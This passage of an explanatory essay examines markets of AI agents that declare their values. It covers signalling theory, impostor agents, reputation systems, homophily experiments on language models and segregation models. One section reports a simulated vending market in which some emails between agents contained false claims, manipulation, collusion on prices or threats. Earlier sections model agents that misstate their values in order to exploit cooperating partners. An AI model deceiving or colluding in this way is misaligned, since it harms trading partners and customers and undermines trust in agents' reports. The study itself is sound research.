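| 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 1.71 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Cooperators lose their advantage over the average defector when half the defectors lie. Impostors, however, earn exactly 1 more than cooperators in every row, because both receive help equally often and only cooperators give up payoff to provide it. The average defector earns less than cooperators at low values of f only because most defectors are still honest and earn nothing. Principals who copied the highest-earning agents would copy the impostors from the start, so the threshold of one half is not a safety margin.

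Cooperation is also more fragile when it's rare. At these payoffs, cooperators beat the average defector as long as f is below 2x / (1 + 2x). If 90 percent of agents cooperate, about 64 percent of the defectors can lie before the advantage disappears. If only 10 percent cooperate, the limit is about 17 percent, because in a population of 100, 15 impostors would already outnumber the 10 cooperators. Once two thirds of defectors lie, cooperators can't beat the average defector at any share of the population.

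Honest agents can also fail a check by mistake, perhaps because they chose the wrong word for a value. Sobkowicz analyzes a case of Bergstrom's model in which labels are right 80 percent of the time for both types and g is ten times c. If agents pair strictly by label, a population that starts with enough cooperators settles at about 95 percent cooperators, and a few defectors survive because they meet mislabelled cooperators. Sobkowicz then lets mislabelled cooperators, who know their own type, refuse apparent defectors. The only stable populations are then all cooperators or all defectors, and until the population reaches one of these states, mislabelled cooperators struggle to find partners.

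### Why lying spreads

A declaration of values is *cheap talk*, a message that takes no resources to send and that the receiver can't verify. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such messages can still be informative, but only to the extent that the two sides want the same thing.

Their best-known example applies easily to AI agents. A seller's agent knows how careful it is with data, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The buyer's agent wants to trust it exactly as much as it deserves, and the seller's agent wants to be trusted 0.1 more than that. The seller's agent can't credibly report its exact level, because the buyer's agent would expect exaggeration and discount the report. The most its declaration can convey is whether its level is above or below 0.3. If the seller's agent wanted to be trusted 0.25 more than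 it deserved, its declaration could convey nothing.

In the helping game, interests conflict completely because cooperators and defectors both want a cooperator for a partner. Both will send whatever message attracts cooperators, so the message can no longer be used to tell them apart.

Arthur Robson's *secret handshake* (1990) shows how this could happen over time. A few newcomers in a population of defectors adopt a signal and cooperate only with those who give it. They earn nothing against ordinary defectors, like everyone else, but they earn 2 with each other, so they spread. Then another kind of newcomer gives the signal and defects anyway. It earns 3 against the cooperators and spreads even faster, until the signal no longer identifies cooperators. The improvement can last in games where both partners gain from doing the same thing, because an impostor has nothing to gain. By this reasoning,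 a declared preference for a certain file format or settlement date should stay reliable much longer than a declared commitment to protect a partner's data at one's own expense.

Costly signals can work better than cheap talk if they are harder for impostors to send than for honest agents. Michael Spence made this point in 1973 about education as a signal to employers. Charging every agent the same fee won't work here because access to a group of honest cooperators is worth 3 per deal to a defector and only 2 to a cooperator. Any fee high enough to keep out defectors would also keep out cooperators.

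A deposit that an agent loses if caught cheating is more promising, because an honest agent gets it back. If one breach in four is detected, a deposit of more than 4 makes cheating less profitable than cooperating. An agent that is going to cheat regardless would stay away only if the deposit exceeded 12. Both thresholds rise as detection gets worse, and an honest agent risks losing its deposit if wrongly accused.

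### Lying to reach the larger group

An agent may also misstate its values to gain potential partners, without intending to cheat. In the market of 100 agents, suppose that the 70 privacy-first agents and the 30 openness-first agents each refuse anyone who declares the other value. An openness-first agent then has 29 potential partners, but it would have 70 if it declared "privacy first". Only the smaller group has this reason to lie, because a privacy-first agent that switched its declaration would go from 69 potential partners to 30.

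The incentive to switch grows as more agents do it. After ten have switched, each of the 20 that still declare "openness first" has 19 potential partners and would have 80 if it switched too. If they all switch, every agent in the market declares "privacy first". About 30 percent of a privacy-first agent's potential partners are then really openness-first, the same share as before anyone checked declarations.

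Whether a false declaration does harm depends on how the agent then behaves. Suppose an openness-first agent declares itself privacy-first. If it keeps the terms private whenever it deals with a privacy-first partner, it does that partner no harm, and the filter has arguably worked, since it changed the agent's conduct. If it publishes the terms anyway, the filter has only deprived the partner of a warning about the agent's real values. The number of false declarations in a market is therefore a poor guide to the number of agents that cheat.

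A hard filter strengthens this motive to lie, because it reduces what the agents it is meant to identify can earn by being honest. In the A and B example, a B that passes itself off as an A earns 6. If As deal with Bs for a payment of 1.5, an honest B earns 4.5, so lying gains it 1.5. If As refuse all Bs, an honest B earns 4, so lying gains it 2.

### Enforcement within a group

Groups of similar traders can also keep each other honest by means other than shared values. The economic historian Avner Greif made the best-known case for this in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), about the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant who shipped goods abroad needed an agent there to sell them, and the agent could easily keep some of the money. Greif used letters preserved in a Cairo synagogue to argue that the Maghribis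 hired one another, shared news of misconduct, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member. When a trader in Jerusalem was accused of embezzlement around 1055, merchants as far away as Sicily reportedly stopped dealing with him until he paid compensation.

Greif argued that even a merchant who had lost nothing would join such a boycott out of self-interest, because a known cheat is more expensive to keep honest. Other members won't hire the cheat, so he has less future business to lose, and an employer would have to pay him more to make honesty worth his while.

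In the helping game, an agent that cheats once saves 1, but if the group finds out and excludes it, it loses 2 on every later deal. The threat of exclusion is enough to deter an agent that expects one further deal if discovery is certain, but the agent must expect more than two if only one breach in four is discovered.

Historians disagree about whether the Maghribis worked this way. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2012) argued that the letters don't show a closed coalition or collective boycotts. In their reading, the merchants dealt with outsiders and relied on courts as well as personal reputation. Greif defended the original account the same year. Because of this dispute, the Maghribis are weak evidence that agents could police themselves by exclusion alone, without courts. But both sides think merchants based their trust on what people had learned about a trader's past conduct,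 not on the values he professed.

A market can match agents on their conduct instead of their declared values. *A Bad Barrel Spoils a Good Apple* examines *meritocratic matching*, which groups people by how much they have cooperated before. Persistent defectors end up with each other, but a defector that reforms can earn its way into a better group, which matching on declared values can't offer. The study also finds that imperfect information threatens the scheme, so records of conduct need to be accurate as well as available.

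Reputations also need to stay with whoever earned them. A merchant whose name was ruined in Sicily couldn't easily start again as someone else, but a principal can relaunch an excluded agent under a new name within minutes. Exclusion would therefore have to apply to the principal as well as the agent.

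## Whether AI agents prefer partners like themselves

An agent can favour similar agents when it chooses a partner or when it decides how to treat a partner it already has, and it can do either without the other. A buyer's agent might choose sellers purely on price but share more information with those that resemble it. Another might refuse every dissimilar seller and treat all the rest alike. Experiments that let agents choose partners are the better guide to whether agents in a market will pair with similar ones, while experiments that assign partners show how a dissimilar agent is likely to be treated once it has been accepted.

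### Joining a social network

In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) had language models build networks. Each network grew from four connected members to 350. At each step, the model played a newcomer with a single attribute, such as being liberal or conservative. It saw the attributes and number of connections of up to 50 randomly selected existing members, and picked three to connect to. Across all the experiments, four models made more than a million such decisions.

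The *assortativity coefficient*, r, measures how much the resulting ties stayed within groups. It is 0 if members mix at random, 1 if no tie crosses between groups, and negative if ties cross more often than they would by chance. In the market of 100 agents, random mixing would put 58 percent of deals within a group. An r of 0.5 would raise that to 79 percent, halfway to complete separation.

When newcomers saw only the number of connections, they mostly picked the best-connected members, and they did the same in larger networks of 1,500. Adding an attribute greatly changed their choices, as these values of r show.

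| Attribute | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Age | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Religious practice | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Ethnicity | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Social class | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Education | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Gender | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Politics was the only attribute that split the network almost completely with every model. With the same values of r, at least 97 percent of deals in the market of 100 agents would be between members of the same group.

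Mehdizadeh and Hilbert name politics and religion as the most divisive attributes, and conclude that shared values matter more to these models than shared status. Their figures support this for politics but hardly for religion. Age has a higher average than religious practice (0.83 against 0.75), and they report no significant difference between religious practice and age, ethnicity or class. They compared no other values, so only the politics result supports their general claim about values.

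Similarity wasn't the only influence on the newcomers' choices. Men connected to women more often than women connected to men, and people without a degree connected to graduates more often than the reverse. In the networks that showed gender, women averaged 7.4 connections and men 4.5. Some members evidently appealed to both groups, and a seller with an excellent reputation might likewise attract customers with different values.

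An eighth attribute, whether a member's interests were "active" or "passive", gave inconsistent results. Gemini's newcomers tended to prefer members with the same type of interests (r = 0.28), Llama's showed no preference, and GPT-4o mini's and Claude's tended to prefer the opposite type (r = −0.22 and −0.32). Mehdizadeh and Hilbert left this attribute out of their averages because the distinction could mean so many things. Matching by declared values could have the same problem, since an agent's card can easily contain words just as vague.

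The set-up may have encouraged homophily. The prompt described a growing social network and told the newcomer its "demographic attributes", which could easily lead a model to imitate people. The agents had nothing to trade, and the only other information they had was each member's popularity. All four models are now old or lightweight, and they sometimes named members who didn't exist. The researchers replaced those names with the closest real ones.

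### Choosing a colleague for a task

*Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, July 2026) reports a different result from 375 trials of a different kind of choice. A host agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 received a task and chose one of six candidates to work with. According to the prompt, the candidates had the same abilities, tools and cost, and differed only in personality. Five were each high on one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the sixth was average on all of them.

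In 150 trials the host had no assigned personality. In the other 225, it had one of the five marked personalities, so it could always choose a candidate exactly like itself.

| Personality | Share of neutral hosts that chose it | Share of hosts with this personality that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 68.7% | 28.9% (13 of 45) |
| Open | 22.0% | 24.4% (11 of 45) |
| Neurotic | 9.3% | 2.2% (1 of 45) |
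| Extraverted | 0% | 0% (0 of 45) |
| Agreeable | 0% | 0% (0 of 45) |
| Average of the five | 20.0% | 11.1% (25 of 225) |

Hosts chose candidates with their own personality 11.1 percent of the time, compared with the 16.7 percent expected from a random pick among six candidates. Comparing them with the neutral hosts is a stricter test because it accounts for some personalities being popular with everyone. By that measure, hosts would have chosen their own kind 20 percent of the time if their own personalities had made no difference.

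Almost all of the shortfall comes from the conscientious hosts. They chose their own kind 13 times, but would have done so about 31 times if they had behaved like neutral hosts. Open hosts chose their own kind slightly more often than neutral hosts did. No host of any kind chose the agreeable candidate. Extraverted hosts never chose the extraverted candidate, and all the other hosts together chose it only three times, so the zeros for agreeable and extraverted hosts are very little evidence about similarity. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a general preference for similar personalities, and much weaker evidence that agents avoid them.

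Wang and colleagues also report that hosts chose partners whose personalities were farther from their own than random choice would produce, with an average distance of 2.51 compared with 2.22. This adds less than it seems to, because each marked personality is equally far from the other four. The average distance therefore depends only on how often hosts chose a candidate with their own personality or the one with the average personality.

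The hosts' reasons suggest that they instead treated personality as a qualification, although they had been told that ability was equal. Neutral hosts took the open candidate for every creative task and the conscientious one for 97 percent of planning and problem-solving tasks. For analytical tasks they took the neurotic candidate 37 percent of the time, usually because it would anticipate flaws. Conscientious hosts seem to have treated the traits as substitutes, in Becker's terms, reasoning that they already supplied the discipline and needed someone to have ideas or spot risks.

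The wording of the descriptions may have mattered as much as the traits. Each description included a drawback, and the agreeable candidate was said to be reluctant to voice disagreement "even when it might be useful", which makes for a less appealing colleague. Wang and colleagues tested one model and one set of descriptions, so it isn't clear how much of the pattern would hold with different wording.

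### Delegating to the same vendor

Agents also choose partners when they delegate part of a job. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models from seven vendors long tasks and let each one delegate subtasks to any of the other ten by name. It compared how often a model chose a peer from its own vendor with the rate expected by chance. For example, if a vendor has three models in the pool, each would pick one of the other two 20 percent of the time when choosing at random.

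GPT-5.5 delegated to its own vendor's models at 3.65 times the chance rate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.85 times, DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 1.53 times and Gemini 3 Flash at 1.48 times. Anthropic's models showed no preference for or against their own vendor, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its own vendor at only 0.70 times the chance rate. The two largest ratios come from small numbers of delegations, 52 for GPT-5.5 and 27 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

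As in the personality experiment, random choice is a questionable baseline because some partners were popular with everyone. When models delegated outside their own vendor, they sent a disproportionate share of the work to Anthropic and Google. An Anthropic model that chose Anthropic peers at the chance rate may therefore have chosen them less often than other vendors' models did. Isolating a preference for one's own vendor would require comparing how often a vendor's own models choose it with how often other vendors' models do.

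A high ratio also does not show that a model has an affinity for models from its own vendor. It may have more information about them or recognise their names. Models in this experiment often chose badly when they had only names. They delegated to the peer with the best record on the skill in question 14.2 percent of the time, compared with 29.5 percent when they could look up each peer's record. If the vendor preference comes from a lack of information, access to such records should weaken it. In either case, the preference is based on vendor, which is closer to status than to values.

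### Trust between agents with assigned values

In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025) varied agents' values directly. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle so that neighbours, such as power and achievement, are compatible and opposites, such as power and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), conflict. A prompt told each agent that it was a person who gave far more importance to one of these values than other people do.

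The researchers paired every value with every other and with itself, for 55 pairs. Each pair exchanged ten messages, either about hobbies or about what to prioritise in a home they would share. Each agent then rated its trust in the other from 1 to 5. The researchers ran every combination ten times in English and in Japanese, using Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Values of the pair | Home, English | Hobbies, English | Home, Japanese | Hobbies, Japanese |
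|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4.52 | 3.70 | 4.15 | 3.87 |
| Closely related | 3.97 | 3.15 | 3.97 | 3.74 |
| Neither related nor opposed | 2.90 | 2.27 | 3.62 | 3.23 |
| Opposed | 2.06 | 1.70 | 3.43 | 3.39 |

Trust rose with similarity, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the language. In the English conversations about a home, agents with identical values trusted each other about 2.5 points more than agents with opposed values. In Japanese, the difference was 0.7 points. In the Japanese conversations about hobbies, pairs with opposed values trusted each other slightly more than pairs whose values were different but not opposed. An agent's preference for similar partners may therefore depend on details unrelated to values.

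Trust also depended on which values the agents held. Agents that cared about other people or social order, through values such as benevolence and conformity, tended to trust each other more than agents that cared about their own pleasure or success. This makes sense if the trust rating reflects how a partner is likely to behave. Two agents that both put achievement first have matching values but some reason to be wary of each other, as do a buyer's agent and a seller's agent that are each devoted to their own principal.

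Sakamoto and colleagues come closer than the network, personality and delegation experiments to testing whether shared values create trust, though their agents had no declarations to read. Each agent learned about the other's values from the conversation, and a partner who argues against everything an agent wants in a home gives it good reason for a low rating. The agents also didn't choose their partners, and their ratings had no consequences. An agent might rate a partner 2 out of 5 for trust and still do business with it if it offered a good price.

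### Favouritism towards a visible label

An agent might favour its own group even when membership means nothing. In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues showed that people assigned to arbitrary groups gave more to members of their own group. Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, ran a similar test on six open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

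Each simulation had 20 agents, half in a group called Kappa and half in one called Tilon. On each of 500 turns, the program picked an agent and a partner for it at random. The agent could compliment the partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, respond neutrally, criticise, or gossip about somebody else. Lee ran 20 simulations per model in each of three conditions, 360 in all. Agents couldn't see their partners' group labels in the first condition but could in the other two. In the third, they could cooperate or offer alliances only twice in every ten of their own turns.

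All six models favoured partners from their own group when labels were visible, but none did to any measurable extent when labels were hidden. In one example, an agent that trusted two partners equally greeted the one from the other group politely and, on its next turn, complimented the one from its own group.

For each model, the table gives the largest percentage-point gap Lee reports between how often agents directed a given action at their own group and at the other group.

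| Model | Labels visible | Labels visible, cooperation limited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 30.1 | 16.3 |
| Falcon | 13.8 | 13.5 |
| Mistral | 13.7 | 6.2 |
| Gemma | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| LLaMA | 11.9 | 5.3 |
| OLMo | 6.3 | 0.5 |

These differences are 5 to 16 points in Lee's abstract and 6 to 30 in the results section. The higher range comes from the condition with visible labels and no limit on cooperation. The lower range roughly matches the condition with limited cooperation, except that OLMo showed almost no difference there.

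Agents showed favouritism in whom they directed each action towards, and it hardly affected their overall mix of actions. No model criticised or gossiped more when labels became visible. Agents mostly gave compliments or cooperation to their own group and neutral responses to the other. An auditor who counted actions without checking who received them would find nothing hostile. In a market, a similar agent might answer every enquiry courteously but offer discounts only to its own group.

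Two further experiments narrow down the cause. Lee removed the labels from the list of other agents, so that each agent saw only its own label and its current partner's. Between 34 and 80 percent of the bias in trust remained, so agents didn't need constant reminders of the other labels. In another set of simulations, the prompt included a statement that sticking together could benefit the group. Four of the six models became less biased, and three of those four complimented almost everybody. Agents therefore probably didn't favour their group because they thought they had been asked to, since the statement would then have been expected to increase the bias.

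Lee also tracked trust. A compliment raised trust on both sides, and agents could see their trust scores, so early favouritism led to more favouritism. Even so, the network of trusting pairs became assortative in only two models, with an r of 0.09 for Qwen3 and 0.08 for Falcon, far below the 0.94 or more for politics in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's networks. The models and measures differ, but one likely reason for the gap is that Lee's agents had to keep meeting the other group. Unequal treatment alone may separate a market much less than the freedom to refuse partners does.

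### Factions in teams with a shared goal

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, let agents choose whom to talk to in teams of 9, 12 or 25, drawn from three to five families of open-weight models. In one game, the agents voted in rounds until one candidate for leader had at least three quarters of the votes. In another, they voted to remove members until only a few were left. After each vote, every agent sent a message to two others it chose. The whole team succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained by supporting its own family.

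Some teams saw no family labels, some saw the true ones, and some saw shuffled labels that were false for every agent. Factions appeared in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled labels and in none of the 12 without. The researchers measured how closely the teams' internal groupings matched the labels, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Without labels, the scores were between 0.02 and 0.08. With true labels, they were 0.24 to 0.53 in the leadership game and 0.55 to 0.76 in the removal game. With shuffled labels, the groupings followed the false label much more closely than the real model. Replacing family names with colours such as teal and coral also produced factions, so the names' reputations can't be the whole explanation.

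The factions made teams less efficient and less successful. With true labels, teams needed on average 30 percent more rounds and 55 percent more tokens (the units of text that models read and write), and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent. In another test, teams elected a leader whose answer to a difficult science question counted as the team's answer. Labelled teams were right about a tenth less often than unlabelled ones, even though loyalty to a label had no bearing on the question.

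### Selection and influence

Agents with the same label could come to vote alike because they chose to talk to each other (*selection*) or because they were more willing to follow each other's lead (*influence*). Del Giudice and colleagues measured how often an agent that received a message cast its next vote the same way as the sender. Senders chose their recipients, so both processes could contribute to the factions.

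To isolate influence, the researchers also calculated the probability that each agent's model assigned to each peer's vote, given everything the agent had seen so far. Models assigned barely higher probability to votes from their own family when there were no labels, but when labels were shown they favoured the votes of peers who shared their label, even if it was false. This kind of deference also affects how well agents catch one another's errors. Messages written by a model's own family were slightly more predictable to it, but this effect depended on the real model rather than the false label.

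Lee's random pairing rules out selection, which makes the favouritism easier to interpret. Records from an open market or a social network of agents would rarely rule it out. If two trading partners declare the same values, an investigator would need dated copies of their cards to know whether the values matched before the two first dealt with each other. Without those copies, the investigator could easily mistake agents that copied their partners for agents that had picked similar ones.

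### Shared provider in a simulated market

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed a market simulation in which agents ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Unlike the experiments described so far, this one involved money. The 13 models included some of the strongest then available, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. The paper's main classifier labelled 12.6 percent of the 2,583 emails between agents as misaligned, meaning that they contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat.

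The estimated link between sharing a provider and misalignment in these emails depended on which model classified them. With a Claude model as the classifier, the odds that an email was misaligned were 1.12 times as high when sender and recipient came from the same provider (95 percent confidence interval 0.74 to 1.68). The ratio was 1.44 (0.93 to 2.22) with Gemini and 1.71 (1.15 to 2.55) with GPT, and only the GPT result is statistically significant. Li and colleagues call the question unresolved, which is more accurate than calling the result null.

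Even a firm ratio above 1 would be hard to interpret. It could mean that agents deceive relatives more often, the opposite of favouritism. But about a fifth of the misaligned emails involved collusion, and a proposal to raise prices together favours the recipient at customers' expense. The agents may also not have known who their relatives were. In the one email the paper reproduces in full, the sender is "Charlie Downs", a fellow vending operator. If agents couldn't see each other's providers, the results of Lee and of Del Giudice and colleagues would suggest little favouritism.

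The partner's conduct was a better predictor. If any of the last five emails an agent had received from a partner was misaligned, the odds that the agent's next email would be misaligned were 1.65 times as high. This association appeared with several statistical methods, though it doesn't prove that one email caused the other.

### Qualification or membership?

These findings are less contradictory than they look if agents interpret the same kind of information in two ways. When a trait seems relevant to the job, agents may treat it as a qualification and choose a partner who has the right trait, whether or not they share it. They may treat other traits as signs of group membership and favour partners who share them.

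The personality experiment fits the first reading, since hosts chose partners to suit the task and conscientious hosts looked for traits they lacked. The results for Kappa, Tilon, teal and coral fit the second, because those labels carry no information about ability. The results for politics among newcomers to a social network also fit the second. The unclear results for "active" and "passive" interests are at least compatible with this account, as the models had no obvious way to interpret the trait in either sense.

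Agents can divide into groups even when they have a task. Del Giudice and colleagues gave teams of agents science questions to answer, and the teams still formed factions. The deciding factor seems to be whether the label gives useful information about the task. This explanation also leaves out status. Newcomers without a degree sought out graduates in a network where no agent had any work to do.

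A more serious problem is that the evidence comes from comparing experiments that differ in almost everything. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert used different models, traits and prompts from Wang and colleagues, and any of these might explain the opposite results. A proper test, which none of these researchers ran, would keep the model and the candidates the same and vary only the purpose of the choice. For instance, an openness-first agent could choose between a privacy-first and an openness-first candidate, once for handling medical records and once for joining a trading club. If it treats values as qualifications when they are relevant, it should pick the privacy-first candidate for the records and perhaps the openness-first one for the club. If it just prefers candidates like itself, it should pick the openness-first candidate both times.

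If the account is right, the wording of declarations will affect how much agents in a market sort by declared values. Agents would probably read "thorough" and "fast" as descriptions of a service, and partner freely with agents that declare either. They might read the name of a political movement or a values coalition as taking a side. "Privacy first" could be read either way, depending on whether the deal involves anything private.

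### How close this comes to declared values

None of these experiments gave agents a published list of values and asked them to choose a trading partner. Sakamoto and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of values, but their agents rated assigned partners after talking to them. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert come closest to testing the choice of partner, because a newcomer in their experiment sees a label such as "conservative" beside a member's name, which is much like a declaration. Both studies used models that are now old. The results from Lee and from Del Giudice and colleagues would apply to declared values to the extent that agents treat a declaration as a badge, and both come from open-weight models much smaller than the leading ones. The evidence from more capable models, in DecisionBench and the vending simulation, concerns vendors and providers rather than declared values.

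The experiments also leave out price. A newcomer that preferred its own side gave up some popular connections, but no agent had to decide how much more it would pay to deal with a compatible partner. The results therefore don't show whether the agents have a mild preference, which a small discount would overcome, or would refuse incompatible partners at any price.

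## How individual choices can split a market into separate groups

A market can split into separate groups even if all its members would be content to mix. The standard demonstration is Thomas Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), a study of housing that anyone can repeat with coins.

Schelling wrote out a random row of 35 stars and 35 zeros, each representing a resident. Residents wanted at least four of their eight nearest neighbours to be of their own kind, and 26 of them had fewer. One by one, these residents moved to the nearest place that met their demand. Their moves changed other residents' surroundings, so some who had been content then moved too. After two rounds everybody was satisfied, and the row consisted of six solid blocks. On average, 81.5 percent of a resident's neighbours were now of the same kind, although nobody had asked for more than half, and 30 of the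 70 residents had no neighbour of the other kind. An alternating row of stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone. As Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen (2009) point out, total segregation can arise in Schelling's model even when it doesn't match individuals' preferences.

On a two-dimensional board, the result depended heavily on how much residents demanded. When two equal groups wanted half their neighbours to be like themselves, like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by at least four to one. When they wanted about a third, the ratio stayed below 1.5 to one. Mild demands have a stronger effect in the segregation model in NetLogo, a simulation program, where residents who want 30 percent similar neighbours end up with 70 percent on average. The level of demand that produces marked separation therefore depends on details of the set-up. Residents may also have no complaints about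 separation. In *Eco3S* (2026), another simulation, average satisfaction rose as the share of similar neighbours went from 53 to 75 percent.

Separation is stronger when the groups are unequal in size. When one group outnumbered the other two to one, a demand that about a third of neighbors be from the same group was enough to raise the minority's share of its own neighborhoods from one-third to two-thirds.

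### From neighbourhoods to platforms

A platform is the closest thing to a neighbourhood in an agent market. Suppose the 100 agents start on two platforms, each with 35 privacy-first and 15 openness-first agents. No agent refuses a deal, and principals don't mind being in the minority as long as at least 30 percent of the agents on their platform share their values.

One openness-first agent then leaves platform A for platform B because B's fees are lower. The remaining 14 openness-first agents on A are now 28.6 percent of its members, so they start to leave too, and each departure gives the others more reason to follow. Platform A ends up with only 35 privacy-first agents, while B has 35 privacy-first and 30 openness-first agents. If agents pick partners at random on their own platforms, about 67 percent of deals are now between agents with the same declaration, up from about 57 percent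 before the first agent left.

The change is hard to reverse because fifteen openness-first agents would have to return to A together. One that returned by itself would make up 3 percent of A's members, so none would want to go first.

Principals also choose platforms for their fees, range of goods and reliability, which can keep a platform mixed. Similarly, *SocioVerse2* (2026) notes that real households weigh a neighbourhood's composition alongside schools, safety, transport and cost, which Schelling's model leaves out. It also notes that very different individual reasoning can produce the same overall level of segregation. A separated market is therefore poor evidence of what its principals want.

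### Measuring the separation

To calculate the assortativity coefficient, r, Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, divides the excess of within-group ties over random mixing by the largest excess possible. If 10 percent of deals in the market of 100 agents are mixed, 90 percent stay within groups instead of the 58 percent expected at random, so

r = (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.76.

The two platforms in the last example have an r of only about 0.2. Newman calculates 0.62 for sexual partnerships by race, using data from a 1992 study of heterosexuals in San Francisco, and 0.59 for American college football games by conference. The schedule determines which football teams play each other, so a high r can reflect opportunity rather than choice.

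At an r of 0.76, mixed deals make up about 17 percent of the openness-first group's business but only 7 percent of the privacy-first group's, because every mixed deal involves one agent from each group and the openness-first group is smaller. If the remaining mixed deals stopped, the openness-first group would lose a larger share of its business.

The 58 percent baseline assumes that every agent makes the same number of deals. If privacy-first agents accounted for 80 percent of all trading, random mixing would keep 68 percent of deals within groups, and the same 10 percent of mixed deals would give an r of 0.69. An analyst who based the baseline on the number of agents rather than their share of deals would overstate the separation here.

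### Preference, opportunity and group size

In Schelling's model, residents respond to whoever is already nearby, whereas in *An Economic Model of Friendship* (Currarini, Jackson and Pin, 2007), people decide only how long to keep looking for friends. Looking takes time, and each new friend adds less benefit than the one before. People meet others who are also looking and befriend everyone they meet.

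Suppose people get more out of friends of their own type. Members of the larger group meet their own type more often, so they find the search more rewarding and stay in the pool longer. Their share of the pool grows, so the smaller group finds the search less rewarding and leaves sooner. In one of Currarini and colleagues' examples, a friend of the other type counts half as much as one of the same type, and one group is twice the size of the other. The larger group then forms 73 percent of its friendships within the group and the smaller group 27 percent. Members of the larger group also make 37 percent more friends.

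With 70 privacy-first and 30 openness-first agents, the same formula gives the groups 77 and 23 percent of deals, so privacy-first agents make 44 percent more deals each. But r would be 0, because deals are random among the agents still looking. Since r doesn't measure how much less the minority trades, anyone monitoring a market for separation would also need to count each group's deals.

This kind of preference alone can't explain a market where both groups deal with their own members more than their shares of the population would predict. If agents meet at random, one group's rate of in-group dealing can exceed its population share only if the other group's rate falls short. For both to exceed their shares, agents must be more likely to meet members of their own group. Currarini and colleagues found that both groups can exceed their shares in friendships by race, using data from 84 American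 schools. In one school, 51 percent of students were white and 38 percent were Black, but 85 percent of each group's friendships were within the group. Across the schools, members of small minorities had about six friends each, while members of large majorities had more than eight. The model reproduced these patterns only when it included both a preference and a bias in meetings.

The case for preference is weaker than the case for bias in meetings. Currarini and colleagues acknowledge that members of larger groups might have more friends because they meet people faster, even if nobody cared about race. An agent market could have the same ambiguity. A hard filter prevents incompatible agents from matching, so it has much the same effect as a strong bias in who meets whom.

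### How strict filters shrink choice

Suppose a buyer's agent can choose from 1,000 suppliers and requires them to share its principal's position on five yes-or-no values. If suppliers are evenly split on each value and the values are independent, each requirement halves the list.

| Requirement | Suppliers left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Agreement on one value | 500 |
| Agreement on three values | 125 |
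| Agreement on all five | 31 |
| Agreement on at least four of the five | 188 |
| All five, for a buyer who sides with 70 percent of suppliers on each | 168 |
| All five, for a buyer who sides with 30 percent of suppliers on each | 2 |

Allowing a single disagreement leaves six times as many suppliers as requiring full agreement. Requiring full agreement also leaves a buyer with minority values only 2 suppliers, compared with 168 for a buyer with majority values. The number of suppliers left also depends on whether the five values are independent. If agreement on one value guaranteed agreement on the rest, 500 suppliers would remain.

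The filter raises the price more when fewer suppliers can do the job. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 can, and their quotes are spread evenly between $100 and $200. The cheapest quote averages about $101. If the filter leaves three suppliers, the cheapest averages $125. If all 1,000 could do the job, 31 would remain and the cheapest would average about $103, so the filter would cost the buyer very little. For the buyer with minority values, the filter would leave none of the 100 capable suppliers about 78 percent of the time.

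Waiting times grow in the same way when suppliers have limited capacity. If a supplier becomes free every six minutes on average, a buyer that accepts one in 32 suppliers will wait a little over three hours.

These prices assume that suppliers ignore the filter when setting quotes. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, let sellers respond. In their model, buyers' agents put sellers through a series of pass-or-fail checks before buying. Making the checks more thorough can leave buyers worse off overall, because sellers that pass face fewer rivals and can charge more. Lucier and colleagues prove that this can happen in some markets, not that it usually does. The checks in their model also screen out products that don't meet buyers' needs, whereas a check on declared values may have nothing to do with the product.

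### Newcomers

New agents have trouble finding work even without value filters. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes early marketplaces where agents can enter easily and verification is limited, so clients struggle to identify capable agents until those agents have a work history. A hard filter reduces the number of clients who might give a newcomer its first job. If the two groups rarely deal with each other, a good record in one may be of little use in the other.

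Early refusals can have lasting effects. In Lucier and colleagues' model, a seller can become "lost" when buyers grow so pessimistic about it that they stop inspecting it, because they then learn nothing more that could correct their view. The risk is greater when a platform publishes only whether a seller passed inspection and not which check it failed. If an openness-first newcomer's first ten enquiries came from privacy-first buyers who turned it down over values, it might look like a supplier that had failed ten inspections for poor work. Later buyers who shared its values could then avoid it.

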